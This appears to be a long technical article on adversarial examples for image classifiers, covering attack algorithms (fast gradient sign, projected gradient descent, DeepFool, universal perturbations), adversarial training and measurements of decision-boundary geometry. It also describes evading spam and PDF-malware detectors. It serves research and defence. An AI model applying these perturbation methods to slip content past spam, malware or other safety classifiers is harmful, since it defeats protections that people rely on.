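# Adversarial examples and what they show about the geometry of learned classifiers

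## What adversarial examples are and how they were found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained classifier mislabels it, although the change is too slight for a person to see. Most of the research concerns images, and the standard example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every pixel value up or down by .007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

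Adversarial examples are an obvious security concern, but they are also a puzzle about geometry. A network divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels. A random change too small to notice usually leaves an image in the same region, but a carefully chosen change of that size almost always moves it into another. This is surprising because a network that labels most new photographs correctly must divide the space in some sensible way, and researchers still disagree about why it happens.

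### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The image is therefore a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called the input space. The handwritten digits in the MNIST set are 28 by 28 pixels in grey, so their input space has 784 dimensions. For photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, the input space typically has about 150,000.

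A classifier is a function on this space. It takes a point $x$ and returns one number per class, the class scores (or logits) $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, and its label is the class with the highest score:

$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

The last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "Confidence" means the highest of these probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability.

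The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. It divides the input space into regions, one or more per class. An adversarial perturbation is a short vector that, when added to an input, moves it across the boundary.

Finding such a vector requires knowing how the scores change with the input. The gradient of class $k$'s score with respect to the input, $\nabla_x f_k(x)$, has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for the parameters during training, can also compute this one, using about as much computation as one extra pass through the network. The gradient gives the slope at $x$, which may differ from the slope a few steps away.

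Whether a perturbation $\delta$ counts as small depends on the norm, that is, on how one measures length. Two norms do most of the work in this literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. They can rank the same two changes in opposite order. In a CIFAR-10 picture with values between 0 and 1, changing one pixel's red value from 0 to 1 produces a visible red speck, and both norms of that change are 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of only about 0.031, but an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, because the small changes add up. The speck is therefore the smaller change in L2, even though it is about 32 times larger in L-infinity.

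An attacker's budget, written ε, is a cap on the size of the change under one of these norms. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity. Neither norm models human sight well. Shifting a finely textured picture one pixel to the left can be a large change under both, yet nobody would notice it. Researchers use the norms because they are easy to compute and because, at small enough budgets, every image within the cap looks the same to a person.

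### From spam filters to image networks

Researchers studied attacks on classifiers before deep networks made them famous. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004 and object to newcomers who date it from 2014. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues studied how spam could evade filters, and Lowd and Meek did so soon afterwards. These filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added the weights up. A few well-chosen edits, such as misspelling words typical of spam or adding words typical of honest mail, got a message through while keeping it readable.

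Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) moved from word lists to gradients in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, work they first presented in 2013. Their classifier computes a number $g(x)$, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and looks for the point with the lowest $g(x)$ within a distance $d_{\max}$ of it. The search uses gradient descent, taking small steps against the gradient of $g$ and projecting the point back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. With a linear classifier for two MNIST digits, they turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labelled "7" but that only weakly resembled a 7.

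They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, which classified each file by counting the keywords in its structure. Deleting content can break a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had no copy of the detector and planned the additions using a substitute, trained on 100 files that the real detector had labeled.

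In that paper, neural networks looked much safer than the linear detectors because $g$ was almost flat over wide regions, so gradient descent stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, descent resumed and evasion rose. This result matters for all later measurements because the failure of one attack is weak evidence that no perturbation exists.

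Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the subject from curiosity about what deep networks learn, and gave adversarial examples their name. For an image $x$ and any wrong label $l$ they posed the problem

$$\min_r \ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $m$ is the number of values in the image. In words: find the nearest legal image that the network labels $l$. The exact problem is hard, so they replaced the constraint on the label with a penalty and minimised

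$$c\,\|r\|_2 + L(\theta, x+r, l)$$

over legal images, searching over the constant $c$ for a small perturbation that still got the label $l$. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard routine that uses gradients and an estimate of curvature.

They tried it on linear classifiers and small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, on AlexNet (the convolutional network for ImageNet photographs), and on QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. In every network and for every sample, they found a perturbation that was hard to see. They measured its size as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. For AlexNet, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 grey levels, and changes that small were enough to make the network label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". For the small MNIST networks, the average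 was about 0.06, or fifteen grey levels. A linear classifier held to very small weights needed 0.14, but it also got a fifth of the ordinary test digits wrong.

More surprisingly, a perturbation computed on one network can also fool another, which is called transfer. To test whether adversarial examples depended on the accidents of a particular training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three networks: two with different architectures on one half, and a third with the first network's architecture on the other. They computed minimal perturbations for the first network and gave the resulting images to the other two. The network that shared its training data misclassified 26.2% of them. The network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they lengthened the same perturbations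 from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. The direction of a perturbation therefore transfers between networks, even ones that share no training images, much better than the exact distance to the boundary does.

### How an attack computes the perturbation

L-BFGS was slow. The method behind the panda, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, needs one gradient and no search:

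$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and backpropagates to the input to find the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker then raises every value whose slope is positive by ε and lowers every value whose slope is negative by ε, ignoring the size of the slopes. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity limit would raise it more, because this one changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed, in the direction that increases the loss. To steer the network towards a chosen wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and moves against the gradient instead.

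The loss is not exactly linear, and a single long step can overshoot or go astray. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that the method's designers built it for speed and never meant it to find the smallest perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues had already improved on it by taking several smaller steps and clipping the result to the same ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this iterated version, projected gradient descent, the standard attack:

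$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, α is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into $S$. For an L-infinity budget, the projection moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original back to a distance of exactly ε. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, recomputes the gradient at each step, and may run again from other starting points. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2, so a pixel that starts at its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps and stays there.

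They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, but their losses were nearly equal, so each image had many different adversarial perturbations that were about equally bad. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better than theirs.

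These two methods fix the budget and push the loss up as far as it will go. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, answers a more geometric question: how far away is the boundary? With two classes and a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the boundary is the flat surface where $f(x) = 0$, and the shortest way there is straight along $w$:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

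If the score is 3 and $w$ has length 10, the boundary is 0.3 away. A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates it as flat at each step. With many classes, it computes two things for each rival class $k$: the gap between that class's score and the original label's score, and the difference between their gradients. The size of the gap divided by the length of the gradient difference estimates the distance to the boundary with class $k$. DeepFool moves the point to the nearest of these flat boundaries, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure that the point lands on the far side.

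The procedure is greedy and may not return the smallest perturbation, so the length of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the true distance. This bound is much tighter than the one from the fast gradient sign method. On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, while the fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much, to fool the network on 90% of the images.

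### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

If an attack can produce mistakes on demand, one can train on them. Adversarial training does this continuously: at every training step it attacks the current network, and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem within a problem,

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

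The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images it produces. An earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on the clean image with the loss on its fast-gradient-sign version. Both methods have to recompute the perturbations throughout training because each weight update changes the network. Training this way makes the network more robust to adversarial examples, but only partially.

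Such networks are judged by their robust accuracy, which is the share of test images they label correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the budget. Testers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. Because a better attack might succeed on some of those images, the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It also depends on which attack is used. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty steps, all with the same budget.

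Networks trained in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, do far worse under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images has 0% accuracy under attack at the 8/255 budget. They also judge that even the best defended networks are still far less robust than human vision.

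### What an explanation has to account for

The experiments leave six facts on the table, some of them firmer than others.

- The perturbations are tiny. This holds best for photographs. DeepFool's averages were about 0.2% of the image's length for GoogLeNet and 2 to 3% for CIFAR-10 networks, but 10 to 20% for MNIST, where the change is often plain to see even though the digit stays readable.
- They exist near almost every input. A robust accuracy of 0% means that the attacks succeeded on every test image the network had got right, and not just on a few awkward ones near the edge of their class.
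- Random noise of the same size does next to nothing. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, so that people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Adversarial changes of 0.06 brought it to zero. Random noise has, on average, no component along any given direction, so it mostly misses the directions that matter.
- The wrong answer is often confident. With a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 the fast gradient sign method produced errors on 87% of images, with an average probability of 96.6% for the wrong labels. (DeepFool's results are less confident by design, since it stops just past the boundary, where two classes nearly tie.)
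- The perturbation looks like noise to people. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, where the most damaging perturbation is simply the sign pattern of the weights. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and a person looking at it would not guess that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s.
- It often works elsewhere too. Many perturbations transfer to other networks, and there are also universal perturbations, single fixed patterns that change the label of a large share of all images. Universal perturbations are typically much larger than the ones DeepFool finds for a single image.

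Several explanations have been proposed, and some are compatible. The linear account is that class scores respond almost linearly to the input, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one. The tilted-boundary account is that the decision boundary lies at a shallow angle to the data manifold, the low-dimensional set near which natural images are supposed to lie, and so passes close to all of them. Another explanation, based on a family of theorems, is dimension itself, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even a small region of errors can be close to nearly every point. Others argue that the training data determine the labels only near the data manifold and leave the network's behaviour elsewhere more or less to chance. Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which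 they find has so many dimensions that every image is close to it. The superposition account is that a layer may store more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and changing one disturbs others.

According to the non-robust-feature account, natural images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and training a network only for accuracy favors using them. The cooperative reading, which the later sections cover most fully, is similar. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue that the directions in input space along which a network is easiest to attack are the same ones it uses to label ordinary images correctly, so suppressing its response to them also reduces accuracy.

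## Measurements of decision boundaries around natural images

The most direct way to study a decision boundary is to start at an image, move in a chosen direction, and note where the network's label changes. Repeating this for many directions and images reveals the local shape of the boundary. The results hold only for the images and networks sampled. They don't explain why training produced that shape, but they can rule out explanations that require a different shape.

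### Distance in random directions

Suppose that an image lies at distance $r$ from a flat boundary, and let $n$ be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. A step of length $t$ in some other direction $v$, also of length 1, brings the image closer by $t\,(v \cdot n)$, so it reaches the boundary when

$$t = \frac{r}{v \cdot n}.$$

An attacker chooses $v = n$ and needs a step of only $t = r$. For a random $v$, the squares of its $d$ components add up to 1, so each square is $1/d$ on average, and $v \cdot n$ typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The step in a random direction is therefore about $r\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 times $r$ for CIFAR-10, where $d = 3{,}072$, and nearly 400 times $r$ for ImageNet photographs. These are typical values, but the spread is wide, and about one random line in twenty meets the boundary within half the typical distance. The difference in step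 size explains how an image can keep its label under clearly visible noise when an invisible change in the right direction would alter it.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved this relation for flat boundaries and extended it to gently curved ones. The paper also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. The projection of $n$ onto such a subspace has length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the attacker needs a step of about $r\sqrt{d/m}$. If only 1% of the dimensions are available, the step is about ten times $r$, which may still be too small to see in a photograph.

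They tested the formula on two small networks (for MNIST and CIFAR-10) and two ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces that ranged from the whole input space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. On average, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance. They didn't test the formula on single random directions, for which the paper gives only an illustration of a cauliflower classified as an "artichoke" after plainly visible noise is added.

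Fawzi and colleagues took the close fit as a sign that the boundaries are nearly flat, since their proof requires near-flatness. For subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the proof requires that a ball with a radius of roughly 500 times $r$ can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. They could not measure this worst-case curvature directly, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary looked almost straight except at corners where boundaries with different classes meet.

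### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular perturbations. The perturbations grew longer only slowly, and even the fiftieth was hard to see. For an ordinary network with 95% accuracy, a step of L2 length 0.25 cut accuracy to 2% along the first direction and to 10% along the tenth. A step of 0.5, less than a third of the L2 length that the usual 8/255 budget permits, cut accuracy to zero along each of the first ten directions.

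The fifty nearby crossings suggest that the boundaries bend. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an image has at most nine boundaries between its own class and the others. If all nine were flat, an exact search would find no more crossings after nine directions, because a direction perpendicular to all nine normals never reaches any of the boundaries. The search is approximate, so the crossings do not prove that the boundaries bend.

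Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the fifty they had found, and the boundary was usually close in those directions too. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, contrary to a suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that they are isolated points.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested whether a path could connect two images with the same label without the label changing along the way. Their algorithm first tries a straight line. If the label changes along the line, the algorithm moves the line's midpoint to the nearest point with the right label and repeats the procedure on each half. On CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, it found a path for all 1,000 pairs of natural images. It also succeeded for 1,000 pairs in which one image had the label only because of an adversarial perturbation,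 and for 1,000 in which one image was perturbed random noise. This suggests that an adversarial "puma" lies in the same connected region as real pumas, although the label was checked only at sampled points along each path. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) reports evidence that these regions also have no holes, so any loop inside one can shrink to a point without leaving it.

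The regions are not convex, however. A straight line between two images with the same label stayed inside the region about 80% of the time, but random mixtures of five or more such images usually fell outside it.

### Curvature

Measuring how a boundary bends requires second derivatives. Take a point $z$ on the boundary between an image's own label $i$ and a rival label $j$, and let $F = f_j - f_i$. This difference is zero on the boundary and negative on the image's side. Its gradient $\nabla F(z)$ is perpendicular to the boundary, and its Hessian $H_F$, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives, records how the gradient changes from place to place. Along a direction $v$ of length 1 that is tangent to the boundary, the curvature is

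$$\kappa(z, v) = \frac{v^\top H_F\, v}{\|\nabla F(z)\|_2}.$$

For a circle of radius $R$, given by $F = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - R^2 = 0$, the Hessian is twice the identity matrix and the gradient has length $2R$, so the curvature is $1/R$, as expected. A flat boundary has curvature zero. With this choice of sign, the curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image, as a circle bends around its centre, and negative where it bulges towards the image.

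In a 2017 study, Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two networks, named LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They removed the component along the gradient from the Hessian, divided by the gradient's length and computed the eigenvectors to find the directions in which the boundary bends most. The eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and there are 3,071 of them for a CIFAR-10 image. Most were close to zero, but a few were clearly positive or negative.

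They then asked whether different images share these few curved directions. They collected the most curved directions for 100 training images, extracted those the images had in common, and measured the curvature along them at boundary points near 1,000 unseen images. For LeNet, the boundary was far more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. When drawn as pictures, the shared directions look like small patches of stripes.

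The network was also most sensitive along the shared directions. Noise confined to the first 200 of them changed many more labels than noise of the same length perpendicular to them. For LeNet, the projection of an adversarial perturbation onto these 200 directions had 64% of the perturbation's length, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two images. The figure for noise is what chance predicts, since $\sqrt{200/3072}$ is about 0.255. Jetley and colleagues later connected the curved directions with class identity.

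Fawzi and colleagues write that the curvature of the decision boundary near natural images is negative when averaged over all directions, although one of their tables gives the opposite sign. Paiton and colleagues, who state their sign convention, also found that the boundaries of ordinary networks tend towards negative curvature near natural images. Fawzi and colleagues used this negative bias to detect attacks. A minimal perturbation moves the image just across the boundary, and from that side the boundary bends the other way, so the average curvature changes sign. On GoogLeNet, this test detected adversarial images with more than 95% accuracy and recovered the original label for 92% of them. It worked less well when they made the perturbations two or five times as long, as expected of a test that relies on the local shape of the boundary.

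Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas contained errors, and they repeated the measurements with a method they checked on simple surfaces of known shape. They also used smooth units instead of the usual ReLUs, which are piecewise linear and so have no useful second derivative. The main finding still held. At boundary points near 50 test images, curvature was notably larger within the adversarial directions than within random ones.

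These measurements don't explain why the boundary has this shape. Fawzi and colleagues write that the network learned during training to curve the boundary along the shared directions and keep it flat elsewhere, but they measured only finished networks and did not vary the training. Paiton and colleagues came closer to a causal test by comparing networks of identical architecture with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks had flatter and more distant boundaries, while differences in architecture or test accuracy mattered much less. The training method therefore affects the shape, but the comparison doesn't show what about ordinary training makes the boundary so close and so curved.

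### Universal perturbations

If different images have similar boundaries around them, one perturbation might work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations as follows. They started with $v = 0$ and went through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever an image $x_i + v$ still had its original label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation $\Delta v_i$ that changed it, and updated

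$$v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}(v + \Delta v_i),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the projection back to the permitted size. They went through the set several times, until $v$ changed enough of the labels.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images and tested it on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Each perturbation had a norm of at most 10 in L-infinity or 2,000 in L2, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Each limit is about 4% of the average image's norm, measured the same way. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changed when the perturbation was added.

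| Network | L-infinity cap of 10 | L2 cap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports a fooling rate of 56% from 16 images, using a different construction.

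A network also has more than one universal perturbation. Shuffling the training images produced perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another, which makes them hard to eliminate through training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images modified with ten different universal perturbations, and a newly computed one still fooled it on 76.2% of images. Repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

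The perturbations also pushed most images towards a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space, but they did not measure the regions.

Random noise with an L2 length of 2,000 changed CaffeNet's labels for only 10% of images, while a universal perturbation of the same length changed about 85%. The $r\sqrt{d}$ relation predicts that noise would need a length of about 20,000 to change the labels of most images. A universal perturbation would need to be about that long too if the boundaries near different images were oriented in unrelated directions.

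Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many images to test whether the perturbations' directions are related. Each perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces. Most of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A random vector of length 2,000 within the subspace's 100 leading directions changed the labels of 38% of new images, nearly four times as many as noise not confined to those directions.

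Shared normals can't be the whole explanation, because a flat boundary has only one near side. If a step $v$ brings an image closer to it, the step $-v$ takes the image further away, so a random vector in the shared subspace moves about half of the images in the wrong direction. Positive curvature removes this limitation. Suppose that $v$ is tangent to the boundary at its nearest point, at distance $r$ from the image, and that the boundary has curvature $\kappa > 0$ along $v$. After a sideways step of length $t$, the boundary has bent towards the image by about $\kappa t^2/2$, so the image crosses it when

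$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2r}{\kappa}}.$$

The sign of $v$ no longer matters. If the boundary curves like a circle of radius $50r$, the step needed to cross it is about $10r$, compared with about $55r$ in a random direction with a flat boundary in CIFAR-10. If the boundaries near most images curve this way along the same direction, a single vector of moderate length will move most images across them.

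*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) formalizes this argument by proving that universal perturbations must exist if there is a shared subspace in which the boundary is positively curved along most directions, and reports that deep networks meet this condition. Sharing negatively curved directions would not be enough. A positively curved subspace is compatible with the negative average curvature, because that average covers thousands of directions, most of them nearly flat. The shared subspace also helps explain why one network can have many different universal perturbations.

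### Labels under growing noise

Distance to the nearest boundary can be misleading if the nearest point lies on a thin spike that random noise would almost never hit. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how much random noise can be added to an image before its label often changes. They made many copies of an image, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and counted how many kept the original label. The image's 0.7-persistence is the largest σ up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies keep the label.

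For an MNIST network with four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, the average persistence was 0.78 for natural digits and 0.08 for adversarial ones. In tests with ImageNet photographs of goldfinches, adversarial images had about a third of the persistence of natural ones for AlexNet and less than a tenth for VGG-16.

Part of this gap arises because attacks look for small perturbations, so they tend to stop soon after crossing the boundary, where even slight noise can push the image back. Bell and colleagues therefore also measured persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch image to its adversarial copy, which VGG-16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped sharply at the boundary, whereas a flat boundary would give equal persistence at equal distances on either side. Bell and colleagues infer that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, with the adversarial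 image inside a cone or some other narrow part of the wrong region. This agrees with the negative average curvature near natural images, since a boundary that bulges towards the image leaves less room on the far side.

The pattern reversed for single-layer MNIST networks, where adversarial images were more persistent than natural ones, by 1.68 to 0.93 in the least regularised network and by 12.22 to 1.92 in the most regularised. These networks also took larger perturbations to fool than most of the others, large enough to move the image deep into the wrong region. They were less accurate too. The most regularised one classified only 87% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 99% for the larger convolutional networks.

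## The argument from linear scores and tilted boundaries

Researchers initially thought that decision boundaries lie so close to natural images because deep networks are extremely non-linear. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

### How small changes add up

The argument starts from the fact that an 8-bit image file can't record differences in pixel value smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same label to two images whose pixel values all differ by less than that.

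Now take a linear score $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the largest increase comes, as in the fast gradient sign method, from $\eta = \epsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)$, and it equals

$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The cap ε stays the same however many inputs there are, while the change in the score can grow in proportion to $n$. With enough inputs, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

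The last premise extends this from linear classifiers to deep networks. A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its input unchanged, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Designers use such units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Sigmoid units are curved, but designers usually tune them to stay in the middle of their range, where they are nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that a deep network's scores are roughly linear near a given image, with the gradient taking the place of $w$.

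An ImageNet network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes every value by 1/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. In a two-class classifier, that is enough to turn 95% confidence in one class into 95% confidence in the other. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. The aligned shift is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or about 388, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The distance to the boundary in a random direction is larger than the distance to its nearest point by the same $\sqrt{d}$ factor.

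### Experiments on shallow and deep models

If deep networks are nearly linear, a single step along the sign of the gradient should fool them as it fools linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a step of 0.25 per pixel, which leaves the digits readable. A shallow softmax classifier, which is linear apart from the final conversion to probabilities, mislabelled 99.9% of the perturbed digits with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network mislabelled 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%.

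They also moved an image of a 4 back and forth along the attack direction and plotted all ten class scores. The curves were visibly made up of straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step lengths.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This kind of non-linearity reduced the confidence of the errors more than their number. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and the deeper models the group trained with enough of this non-linearity to resist attack could not fit the training set well.

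The success of a one-step attack is only indirect evidence of linearity, since the loss could rise along a very uneven path. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, so a more direct test is to find every point where a line crosses from one region to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, did this with an algorithm that works through the network layer by layer and computes where each unit switches on or off. Lines in the attack direction crossed more regions than lines in random directions, and Sotoudeh and Thakur rejected the assumption of local linearity for several networks. They also found that networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust, were considerably more linear than ordinary ones, which is the reverse of what one would expect if linearity made networks vulnerable.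 However, a count of regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them, so a network with many crossings could still be close to linear overall.

### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

The shift of 5.9 means little without the score to which it is added. Doubling every weight and the bias would double the shift, but it would also double the score and leave every label unchanged. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary is

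$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{|f(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|},$$

so vulnerability depends on a ratio. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score can grow with the number of inputs just as the attacker's shift does, in which case more inputs don't make the problem worse.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which in both cases is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

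This experiment shows that higher resolution alone doesn't necessarily increase vulnerability, but it doesn't rule out every effect of dimension. Enlarging an image mostly repeats information, so the weights keep their pattern and the score grows in proportion to $n$. If the extra inputs varied independently and had weights of the same average size and random sign, the spread of scores across ordinary images would grow only as $\sqrt{n}$, while the attacker's shift would still grow as $n$.

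Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images per class, a linear SVM had weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and the image then looks halfway between the classes to a person too. If each weight on the right is 1, changing every pixel by 1/255 moves the score by almost 20, which is more than three times the shift in the ImageNet example, but the score starts 2,500 away from the boundary.

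Their third objection is that MNIST attacks on linear classifiers look nothing like attacks on GoogLeNet. The MNIST perturbations are plainly visible. Tanay and Griffin, unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, also think people can make sense of them, because the weights resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) attributes part of this disagreement to the sign function, which gives the almost irrelevant pixels around the border as much emphasis as the pixels in the digit.

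### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose the input space is a sheet of paper and the data manifold is a horizontal line on it, with the images of one class on the left half of the line and those of another on the right half. Any straight boundary through the midpoint, except the horizontal line itself, separates the classes perfectly. A vertical boundary is far from most of the images, but an almost horizontal one passes close to all of them, so a short vertical step takes any image across it, although natural images never differ in that direction.

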